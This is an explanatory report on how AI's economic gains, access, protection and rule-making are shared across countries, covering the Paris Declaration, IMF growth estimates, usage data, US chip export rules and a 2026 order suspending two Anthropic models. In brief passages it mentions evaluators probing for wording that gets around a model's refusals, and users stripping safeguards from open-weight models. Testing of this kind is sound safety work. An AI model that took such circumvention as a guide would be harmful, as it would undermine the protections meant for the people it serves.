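# Equitable access to AI benefits across nations, and whether AI safety agreements leave out countries that do not build frontier models

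## Who builds advanced AI, and what other countries can gain or lose

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), while people in almost every country use it or live with its effects. The question of equitable access to AI is how those two countries and all the others should share its gains, its risks and the decisions about it. This question is now part of ordinary diplomacy. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in favour of advanced AI that is "widely available to all". The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies, and France, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone among the governments. The United States and China did not sign, as Josh Scott reported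 in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Those absences affect how much the promise can deliver. Sierra Leone's government has no advanced model to make available. The US government can use export rules to decide what American firms may sell abroad. It promised nothing, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The phrase "widely available" also does not specify the price, the terms, or whether a seller may later withdraw access.

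### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts text, images or other data well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The same general-purpose model can write software, draft a letter and answer a medical question. A model is no longer a frontier model once much better ones appear, so a country falls behind if its AI industry stops improving its models.

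Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run models. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute over a few months. Running one takes a little compute for each request, which adds up across millions of users. A country that never trains a model therefore still needs compute to run models, either at home or rented from a data centre abroad.

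Most frontier models run on their developer's servers, and customers use them over the internet, so the developer can raise the price or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, though they still have to pay for the machines. Nobody can recall the copies, which makes these models attractive to governments that fear being cut off. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developers acknowledged the risks of this in the Paris Declaration.

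In an independent evaluation, someone other than the developer tests a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. For example, an evaluator might try to get the model to plan a cyberattack, or look for wording that gets around its refusals. This takes skilled people and access to the model, preferably before its release. Evaluators can learn much less through an ordinary customer account.

A frontier state is a country whose companies train frontier models. At present, these are the United States and, some months behind, China. Microsoft counts seven countries that host "frontier-level" models, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). China's best model was 5.3 months behind the best American one, and South Korea's was 5.9 months behind. On that measure alone, it would be odd to call China a frontier state but not South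 Korea. Compute is a better reason to distinguish them, because the United States and China together hold roughly 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, and matching last spring's best model doesn't show that a developer can build next year's.

### Countries with little in common

"Non-frontier country" means any other country, so countries in this category can differ widely. The six in the table show the range. The figures for AI use come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last column concerns the network of public testing bodies that ten governments and authorities launched in November 2024.

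| Country | Working-age people who use AI, early 2026 | Signed the Paris Declaration | Founding member of the testing network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | 37.3% | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | No | No |
| India | 17.6% | No | No |
| Kenya | 8.7% | No | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | 10.1% (regional figure) | Yes | No |

The United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute that tests models, and its government wants to shape the rules. It hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to win agreement on common safeguards before it legislates at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Canada also wants to shape the rules, and it has to consider what they would cost Cohere, a Canadian developer that also signed the declaration and competes with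 much larger American companies.

The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI use in Microsoft's ranking, more than double the American rate of 31.3%. With use already so high, its pressing concern is whether supply will continue. It is not on the list of nine governments, but it joined a separate French declaration on protecting children (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). India's rate is a quarter of the UAE's, but that still means well over a hundred million people. India also sells software and office services abroad, which AI may do more cheaply, so its use of AI could grow while its earnings from this work fall.

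Kenya has low AI use and no frontier developer, but it is among the countries that test AI. The launch statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists it with the United States, Japan and Singapore. Sierra Leone's level of AI use is less certain, because Microsoft gives the same estimate, 10.1%, to eleven other West African countries, including Nigeria and Mali. Where the company lacks the data for a direct estimate, it uses a regional average, according to the notes in Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The figure therefore does not show how many Sierra Leoneans use AI.

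Microsoft estimates all these percentages from activity on its own products, with adjustments, and counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period. Someone who asked for one recipe therefore counts as much as an engineer who works with AI all day.

### Four ways to be left out

In September 2026, Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired a United Nations Security Council debate on AI. He asked who benefits from AI, who designs it, who is exposed to its dangers, and who must answer for any harm, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). "Benefits" covers both earning money from AI and being able to use it, and countries often have one without the other. A country can therefore lack any of four separate things: income from AI, use of AI, protection from its risks, and a say in its rules.

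Income from AI, meaning profits, wages and tax revenue, goes mainly to whoever owns the models, chips and data centres, or supplies something their owners can't easily get elsewhere. A country that only subscribes to foreign models sends money abroad, and gains only if the work the models do is worth more than the subscription.

Using AI depends on electricity, internet access and basic digital skills. In the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, about 89% of people have electricity, 66% have internet access and 48% have basic digital skills, while 15% of working-age people use AI, according to Microsoft's figures for early 2026. Even if a frontier company gave away its best model, a third of people in these countries would have no internet connection to use it. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates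 that nearly four billion people worldwide lack the basics for taking part in the AI economy. The gap in AI use between the Global North and South is also growing. It rose from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 to 12.6 in the second, when 28.8% of working-age people in the North and 16.2% in the South used AI, according to figures in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

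Countries also need protection from AI they don't use. Criminals can use an AI model to attack a hospital that has never bought one. Protecting the hospital takes early warning, knowledge of what new models can do, and people able to act on both. Rich non-frontier countries have been arranging this among themselves. Under the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments share information about frontier risks and are exploring coordinated evaluations. Sierra Leone may get such information too, but it has no institute comparable to theirs to receive it.

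A country that is only invited to sign finished rules does not have a say in them. At the Security Council debate, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, argued that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She objected to receiving standards that others had already completed without adequate participation from her government.

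A country can have income from AI, widespread use, protection or a say without having the rest, because different people control each one. Income depends on ownership. Use depends on electricity, money, language and companies' willingness to sell, while protection depends on the access that testers get and on their governments' alliances. A say depends on diplomacy and voting rules. China builds frontier models, but Microsoft puts its rate of use at 16.4%, below India's (though data from Microsoft products may well miss a good deal of Chinese activity). The United Arab Emirates leads in use but has no seat among the testers, whereas Kenya has a seat without mass use.

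These kinds of exclusion are connected. Richer countries can buy more chips, and governments with good testers are listened to when others write standards, so the same countries tend to do well on several counts. But a remedy for one kind of exclusion may leave the others as they were. A government that accepts cheap subscriptions in place of a voice has traded influence for access, even if it didn't mean to.

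### What an agreement obliges anyone to do

Governments put their promises about AI into several kinds of document, and the differences in legal force are large.

A declaration is a political statement that creates no legal duty, so a signatory that ignores it loses only some reputation. States can also refuse to sign with few consequences. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that both governments refused to sign an earlier statement at a Paris summit in February 2025, but Britain signed the new one in November 2026. Declarations are attractive because they are quick to agree and open to more signatories. Companies can sign alongside governments, which they ordinarily can't do with a treaty, and latecomers can add their names.

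A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, meaning that they formally accept it under their own law after signing. The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to alainberset.ch, the website of the Council's secretary general, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council members, and it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, the treaty would take effect on 1 May. A state that builds frontier models but never ratified the treaty would have no obligations under it. The 46 Council members negotiated the text with the European Union and eleven other states, including Argentina and Japan, but none of the negotiating states was African.

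Whether a United Nations resolution can bind member states depends on which body adopts it. In the General Assembly every member state has one vote, so Sierra Leone has the same voting power as the United States, but on a subject like AI the Assembly can only recommend. The Security Council can bind all members. It has fifteen seats, and its five permanent members, which include both frontier states, can each veto a decision.

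A supply agreement is a contract to deliver a set quantity of chips or computing hours at a set price by a set date. It is far narrower than a declaration but often worth more to the buyer, who can go to court or arbitration if the seller fails to deliver. It gives the buyer no say in anyone's rules, and the seller's government may still be able to block the shipment. The Pax Silica declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026, is about protecting AI supply chains, but it is not a supply agreement, and no one can sue for chips under it. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, it provides for five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions.

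### What "equitable" could mean

Suppose a frontier company has spare computing capacity to give away, and Canada and Sierra Leone both want it. Under *equal access*, each gets the same offer, though the result depends on whether "the same" means per country or per person. Under *access by need*, Sierra Leone gets more because it has fewer doctors and teachers and less money to buy help elsewhere. Under a *guaranteed minimum*, Sierra Leone gets enough to run, for instance, a reliable service for its clinics, and Canada may then buy as much as it likes. A *fair procedure* requires that both governments had a real part in settling the rule, whatever amounts each country gets.

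People who agree that AI should be equitable can therefore disagree about nearly every actual arrangement. No single meaning of "equitable" suits all four kinds of exclusion.

The sensible way to judge how income from AI is distributed is by need, meaning whether the gains reach the places where an extra dollar does the most good. Equal shares would ignore who paid for the data centres, and few people expect Freetown to earn as much from AI as San Francisco does.

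Countries' access to AI should be judged by whether each has a guaranteed minimum, rather than by whether all have equal access. Sierra Leone doesn't need as many chips as Canada, and equal access to the most dangerous capabilities might leave everyone worse off. The minimum has to include some security of supply, because a country can't build a health service on a model that a foreign company or government may switch off next month. The same standard applies to trades of access for safety commitments, partnerships with a frontier state, and pooling among non-frontier states. All of these are meant to give a country AI it can rely on, so it is fair to ask what the country would still have if its partner withdrew.

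Equality is the best standard for sharing protection from AI risks. A warning can be copied for almost nothing, and a bank in Nairobi is as exposed to a newly found software flaw as a bank in London. Each additional government given early notice of a flaw could leak it, but that risk supports imposing the same secrecy conditions on every government rather than warning only allies. Safety declarations mainly concern protection, so their promises should be judged by whether they protect countries equally.

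Whether countries have a fair say in the rules depends on whether those that will live with a rule could propose and change its wording before it was settled. This test of fair procedure also applies to the declarations and to the United Nations. The dispute over small and universal agreements begins with a disagreement about what fair procedure requires. One side thinks every country must take part from the start, while the other thinks a few can begin as long as the rest can join later.

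## How the economic gains from AI spread across countries

AI can change a country's income in four ways. Workers who use it may get more done. Companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on earn profits, which governments tax. Customers may pay less for goods and services that AI makes cheaper to produce. Countries that sell call-centre work or programming abroad may lose income if their clients need less of both. The best-known estimates mostly cover productivity, so they leave out much of the reason some countries gain and others lose.

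### Productivity from using AI

*The Global Impact of AI*, by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates how much richer AI will make each part of the world over ten years. It starts with the productivity gain in one benchmark country, meaning the extra output that country gets from the same workers and equipment, then uses three numbers to scale that gain for every other region.

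*Exposure* is the share of workers whose jobs overlap heavily with what AI can do. *Preparedness* is a score between 0 and 1 that IMF staff had already worked out for 174 countries, by averaging measures of digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and trade links, and regulation. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, Canada 0.71, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. *Access* is 1 for a region that can get all the AI technology it wants, and 0.5 in a scenario where shortages and export restrictions halve the benefit. The formula is:

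regional gain = benchmark gain × (regional exposure × regional preparedness) ÷ (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access

In services that countries mostly don't trade, such as shops, schools and hospitals, the United States scores 0.67 for exposure to AI and 0.77 for preparedness, which multiply to 0.52. Low-income countries score 0.47 and 0.35, which multiply to 0.16. A low-income country with full access to the technology therefore gets about 32% of the American productivity gain. Most of the shortfall comes from preparedness, since the same country would get 70% if it kept its mix of jobs but had the American preparedness score.

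The benchmark gain is very uncertain. Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF contrast two estimates that use the same framework. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to profitably take over 4.6% of tasks and cut their labour costs by 27%, which raises productivity by about 0.7% in ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the share of tasks at 30% and the saving at 40%, which raises productivity by 6.8%. The IMF team chose two values in between, 1.5% and 4.3% for the United States, and used them in a model of the world economy that includes investment, trade and central banks. The table gives the extra GDP after ten years, assuming every region has full access.

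| Region | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies (e.g. UK, Canada, Japan) | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa (e.g. Brazil, South Africa) | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Other emerging economies, mainly Asian (e.g. India, Indonesia) | 1.0% | 3.0% |
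| Low-income countries (e.g. Nigeria, Bangladesh) | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world (e.g. Kenya, Sierra Leone) | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Every region gains, and the richest gain most. China gains less than its preparedness would suggest because so many of its workers are in manufacturing, where AI overlaps less with what people do. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that this may underrate China, since AI could also improve factory robots. The last row combines every country missing from the paper's list and uses the scores of low-income countries for all of them, including the United Arab Emirates, which leads the world in AI use.

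These gaps are smaller than talk of a great divide suggests. In the high case, the United States gains 2.7 percentage points more than low-income countries over a decade. A poor country could make that up by growing one point a year faster than the United States for three years. But the gap would widen if AI raised output by more. The labour savings behind the more optimistic estimate come from studies published in 2023, and they could be larger now that, as Microsoft describes, coding tools can take on whole software projects. If AI added 30% to American output and low-income countries still gained half as much, they would fall 15 percentage points behind.

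In July 2026, economists in the IMF's Africa Department estimated that AI would add 0.2% to the GDP of Sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, over ten years at current levels of preparedness. They called this "little more than a rounding error" in an article that IPS (2026) republished. With stronger adoption, the estimate rises to about 4% because AI would reach beyond today's digitally connected firms, according to ITWeb Africa's *IMF sees 4% AI growth boost for Africa*. The two estimates amount to 0.02 and 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, respectively.

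The 4% depends on better electricity, internet access and digital skills, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). It is also higher than the 2025 model's high case for any developing region, so it is better read as what Africa could gain if a great deal went right. The 0.2% is well below even the low case in the table, probably because the 2025 model spreads AI across whole industries in proportion to their jobs and the country's score, while most African firms are still offline or nearly so.

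According to Cerutti and colleagues, low-income countries trail the United States most in skills and digital infrastructure, while emerging economies trail by less, but in every area, including innovation and law. A subsidised chatbot does little for a workshop that loses power every afternoon, but it may help a Brazilian law firm a lot if the firm already has computers, broadband and trained staff.

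### Profits and taxes

The IMF model has no foreign ownership of firms. For AI, this leaves out one of the main ways money moves between countries, though the simplification is harmless for most other purposes.

Suppose an accounting firm in Nairobi pays $1,200 a year for AI subscriptions and saves staff time worth $5,000. Kenya is $3,800 better off. The $1,200 goes abroad, where the seller spends part of it on chips, electricity and engineers and keeps the rest as profit. The seller pays tax on that profit mostly to the countries where it reports the profit. Kenya can charge sales tax on the subscription, but Kenyan firms that buy it will probably bear most of that tax.

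How the two sides split the $5,000 depends on competition. If several developers offer equally good models, the price falls towards the cost of running them, and users keep most of the benefit. If only one company has a model good enough for the job, it can raise the price towards $5,000 and leave Kenya with almost nothing. Cerutti and colleagues assume that firms in AI-intensive industries charge 25% above cost at home. On exports, they set the margin at only 5% for firms from advanced and emerging economies. Their results therefore don't include a dominant American developer that charges Kenyans as much as they will pay, so the true gap between the United States and its customers could be wider than the table shows.

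Some of the profits from AI go to countries outside the frontier states. Taiwan makes advanced chips, South Korea makes the memory that goes with them, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print chips, so all three earn money whichever developer leads. Few other countries can follow them, because these industries take decades to build. Profits from selling models or chips are out of reach for Kenya or Sierra Leone for the foreseeable future, but these countries can expect more from local firms that build services on foreign models, as long as the developers leave those firms a margin.

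### Cheaper and free services

One example in the IMF economists' article is a Nigerian teacher who uses a chatbot to help students catch up in maths. The teacher may pay nothing for it, so the students are better off but GDP barely changes, because it counts what people spend and a free service has no price. Growth estimates therefore miss some of what poor countries get from AI. But the many people who can't get online or can't afford the data don't get these unmeasured benefits.

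Paid AI services take a much larger share of income from poorer users. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.4% of the pay of someone who earns $5,000 a month and 10% of the pay of someone who earns $200. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, and they have some reason to, since a low price earns more than no sale. But each request uses computing time that costs them about the same wherever the user is.

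Users can also gain indirectly, when AI makes imported goods and services cheaper, but these gains are probably modest. According to IMF trade data, low-income countries' imports from the industries most exposed to AI, such as software, finance and pharmaceuticals, equal about 2.5% of their GDP. If AI cut the price of all these imports by 10%, a low-income country would save about 0.25% of GDP. Many of the other services that AI may make cheaper aren't traded across borders. For example, if an American clinic halves its paperwork, its own patients may pay less, but the savings won't reach patients in Sierra Leone.

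### Lost export work

Since the 1990s, India and the Philippines have earned a great deal by answering phones, processing claims and writing software for clients in richer countries. AI can do much of this work or help people do it faster, and its effect on exports depends on how clients respond.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, for *Generative AI at Work* (2023). An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% among novice and less-skilled agents. At that average, a client with a fixed number of complaints needs about 12% fewer hours of the agents' time, and none for complaints that a chatbot handles on its own. The Philippines keeps its income only if cheaper support leads clients to buy more of it, or if its companies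 move into work that AI can't yet do.

Software may be different, because demand for it seems to grow as it gets cheaper. Microsoft, which owns the platform GitHub, reports that developers uploaded code changes to it 78% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Employment of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was about 4% higher than a year before. Microsoft takes this as a sign that AI coding tools may be increasing demand for programmers. For India the figures are ambiguous, because they would look the same if American companies were hiring at home because programmers there can now use AI tools to do work that the companies used to send to India.

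The IMF model can't settle the question, because its design rules out most of the loss that countries selling office work abroad could suffer. Cerutti and colleagues treat administrative and support services, the category that contains call centres, as services that countries don't trade, so a Manila call centre in their model has no foreign clients to lose. They treat computer services as tradable but assume that buyers are slow to switch between domestic and foreign suppliers. If AI makes American programming 10% cheaper relative to Indian programming, American firms in the model use only about 6% less Indian work for each unit of American work. For ordinary traded goods, the drop would be about 15%. They justify the lower figure on the grounds that firms have close relations with specialised suppliers, which are hard to replace in the short run. That is reasonable for the year after a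 new AI model comes out, but less so for a decade. The model's 3.0% gain for India's group is therefore probably too high for a country that sells so much office work abroad.

The model does include one effect on exporters. AI raises productivity in American services such as health care and education, which lowers their prices, and the dollar loses some of its real value against poorer countries' currencies. This makes American exports cheaper for foreigners and Indian or Kenyan services more expensive for Americans. Cerutti and colleagues expect this shift to be modest.

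The countries most at risk are therefore those with outsourcing industries, rather than the poorest. Outsourcing grew where people had good English, reliable connections and technical training, which also help a country adopt AI. India may well gain as much in its own banks and hospitals as it loses in its export offices, but different people will gain and lose. Sierra Leone has little office work to lose, but it may lose the chance to answer phones for foreign companies, which was one way for a poor country to start selling services abroad.

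### Who uses AI, and how companies measure it

All the productivity estimates depend on people using AI. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people did so in the second quarter of 2026. The share has risen to 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, while Thailand's is 13.4%, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). Microsoft researchers Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the measure for 147 economies in *Measuring AI Diffusion* and found that it rises strongly with GDP.

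Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, introduced a usage index in September 2025 that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 4% of the working-age people and 1% of the use scores 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. A score of 1 means that people there use Claude as much as the average. Anthropic also reports that the United States has by far the highest total use, followed by India. India's rank is due in large part to its population. The table shows the index alongside Microsoft's figures for early 2026.

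| Country | Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft) | Relative to Microsoft's world average of 17.8% | Anthropic's usage index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Canada | 37.3% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| India | 17.6% | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 10.1% (regional figure) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Microsoft's figures show India as about average in AI use, while Anthropic's show Indians using AI about a quarter as much as the average. Some of the difference may come from the figures' different dates, and some from Indians preferring Claude's competitors. But Anthropic's index also rises with the amount of use, whereas Microsoft counts only users. If Indians mostly ask an occasional question and Singaporeans work with AI all day, both figures could be right, and Anthropic's would be the better guide to productivity. The gap in economic gains from AI between rich and poor countries would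 then be much larger than the gap in the number of users. Singapore uses Claude 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria does.

Both companies' data probably miss some AI use in poorer countries. The IPS article mentions a Kenyan farmer who gets planting advice on a basic phone and is unlikely to appear in data from Microsoft's products or to have a Claude account. Neither company can see much of the AI use at a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Our World in Data notes that Microsoft's estimates are also less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where its coverage is thin.

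The usage figures also cast some doubt on the IMF's preparedness index. Denmark has one of the highest scores in the world, 0.78, but only 31.2% of its working-age people used AI in early 2026. In Spain, which scores 0.65, 44.2% did. Hungary scores 0.56 and had a slightly higher rate than Denmark. South Africa scores 0.50, and IT-Online gives its rate as 23.1%, well above the world average. Danes may use AI more productively than Spaniards, but an index that the forecasts rely on so heavily should better predict which countries adopt AI.

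### Whether poorer countries will catch up

The hopeful view is that cheaper AI will help countries that are behind. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built an advanced model with less computing power than its rivals and published the weights, which Cerutti and colleagues describe as a "glimmer of optimism" for these countries. They compare AI with M-Pesa, the service that let Kenyans send and save money by phone without a bank branch, skipping a stage that richer countries had gone through. AI could likewise give medical or farming advice in places that have never had enough doctors or agronomists.

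The comparison between AI and M-Pesa is fair up to a point. M-Pesa ran on cheap phones that many Kenyans already had, and a Kenyan company collected the fees. An AI service could spread the same way if it works by text message, but not if it needs a laptop and a steady connection. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* concludes that developing countries can gain most from "small AI", meaning affordable tools for a single task, adapted to local languages and needs. A tool that identifies crop disease from a photograph may be worth more to a farmer than a frontier model that can prove theorems. Small AI also makes a country's gains depend less on access to the latest chips. But the World Bank lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as obstacles, and smaller models remove only some of them.

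In the Philippine call centres, AI helped less skilled workers most, but a 34% improvement for novices does little for a country where few people have jobs of that kind. IMF staff estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, against 42% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. Optimists argue that places with fewer experts should gain more if AI has the same effect between countries, but the study compared people who already had the same job.

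More economists expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries than to narrow it. The United Nations Development Programme's December 2025 report, *The Next Great Divergence*, argued that AI could reverse decades in which poorer countries had been catching up. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the near term. They compared growth in 16 industries across 56 economies to see whether knowledge-intensive industries grew faster in countries better prepared for AI. However, they measured growth between 2022 and 2023, when few firms had done much with generative AI, so something else may explain a good part of it. They also used the IMF's preparedness index, as the IMF's forecast does. This is part of the reason the two agree, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

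Early users may also gain a lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that in Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for longer got better results, which could widen existing inequalities. If practice is the reason, a country that adopts AI a year late loses more than a year's benefits. But people who get poor results tend to give up, so experienced users would have better results on average even if practice made no difference.

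AI use grew by about a quarter in both the Global North and the Global South between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The North's rate was 1.75 times the South's at the start and 1.78 times at the end, while the gap between them widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. When two groups grow at the same pace from different starting points, the gap in percentage points widens until the leading group begins to run out of new users. So far, the South has roughly kept pace with the North's growth but has not begun to catch up.

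AI use is also growing unevenly within the South. Of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026, twelve are in Asia, including Thailand, Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia, and none is in Africa. Microsoft attributes much of the growth to models getting better at languages other than English. On one standard test, an OpenAI model from 2023 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English. The gap fell to 9 points with its 2024 successor, and by 2025 a newer model scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. Japanese use of AI rose by about a third in the year to early 2026. The timing fits Microsoft's explanation, but governments also introduced new policies and the models improved in other ways over the same period.

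Language has some effect on how much countries use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries where most people speak a language with little written material online, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. AI use in Laos has since grown by 31%, which suggests that this obstacle can shrink fairly quickly, though building power lines and schools takes longer. Microsoft also finds that the gap in use widens sharply in countries with a GDP per head below $20,000, and most African countries are far below that.

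Parts of Asia have a good chance of catching up in AI use, but most of Africa will probably fall further behind in income unless electricity and skills improve faster than they have. Policy can narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it. Cerutti and colleagues modeled a scenario in which emerging economies in Asia reached Malaysia's level of AI preparedness, those elsewhere reached Chile's, and low-income countries' scores also improved, and even then the richest regions gained most.

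Poorer countries could prepare well for AI and still be unable to get the technology. In the IMF's scenario of limited access, chip shortages and export restrictions halve the productivity gains of every developing region except China. After ten years, GDP in those regions is about one percentage point lower than it would be with full access, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging economies such as India and Brazil lose more than Nigeria or Bangladesh because they were better placed to use the technology.

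## How access to chips and frontier models is granted and withdrawn

The IMF's limited-access scenario represents every restriction as a halving of the gains. Actual restrictions are decisions by particular companies and officials, who can change their minds quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours the company had switched both off for every customer worldwide.

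### From the chip to the user

Suppose a bank in Nairobi wants a frontier model to look for flaws in its payment software. The bank sends its code to a model in a distant data centre, and the model returns a list of flaws. Several companies and governments could have prevented this exchange.

A few companies, led by the American firm Nvidia, design most of the chips that frontier models run on, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. When there aren't enough chips, the designer chooses whose order to fill first. A foreign buyer may also need an export licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can refuse the licence even if the chip never enters the United States, because its rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

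The data centre's owner, often a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, rents out the machines and can close a customer's account. The model's developer decides which countries to serve, what to charge, and how many requests each customer may make. A Kenyan bank that buys software built on the model may not know who the developer is. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that sales platforms and coding tools can pass requests to a restricted model automatically. A decision in Washington could therefore disable a product that the bank bought from a Kenyan software firm. Kenya's government can also block access, for example by forbidding banks to send customer data abroad.

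Everyone who could refuse the bank in this example is American, apart from TSMC and the Kenyan government. If the bank used a Chinese model on a Chinese company's servers, the Chinese government would have much the same power over it.

### Who holds the world's compute

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They count in "H100 equivalents", so a chip that can do twice the work of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. In October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 of these and China 231,000. The other six G7 members (Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) had 79,000 combined, so the United States had nearly fourteen times as many as they did.

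The figures come from a list of AI supercomputers kept by the research group Epoch AI. The list includes only machines that researchers know about, so it could easily undercount China's, because companies there have reasons not to disclose their chips. The totals have also grown substantially since October 2025. Still, the two frontier states' combined share of 90% is close to Microsoft's figure of 86%, which measures data-centre capacity rather than chips.

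A country may host compute that a foreign company can switch off. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Frankfurt, the machines are in Germany, but the company can close German accounts and must follow American law. The EU gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), so Europe probably controls less compute than a count of the machines on its territory would suggest.

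### American rules on chip exports

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including Switzerland, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps. The rule also extended export controls to the weights of some models.

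The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step more narrowly, as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, countries in the middle tier no longer had to worry about the caps, but they lost some predictability, because a government that knows its cap can plan a data centre around it.

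A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers risky, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These groups have long included the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as well as China. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that chips sold there may end up elsewhere.

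The rule also covers rented computing power. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. Without this provision, a Chinese company that couldn't import the chips could have rented the same ones in Malaysia over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule's purpose is to close that gap.

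In the five added countries, buyers with American headquarters don't need the new licence, though the exporter must report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Malaysians can still rent the American company's machines, but the profits go abroad and a foreign company decides whom to serve.

### The June 2026 order

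Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges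 Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

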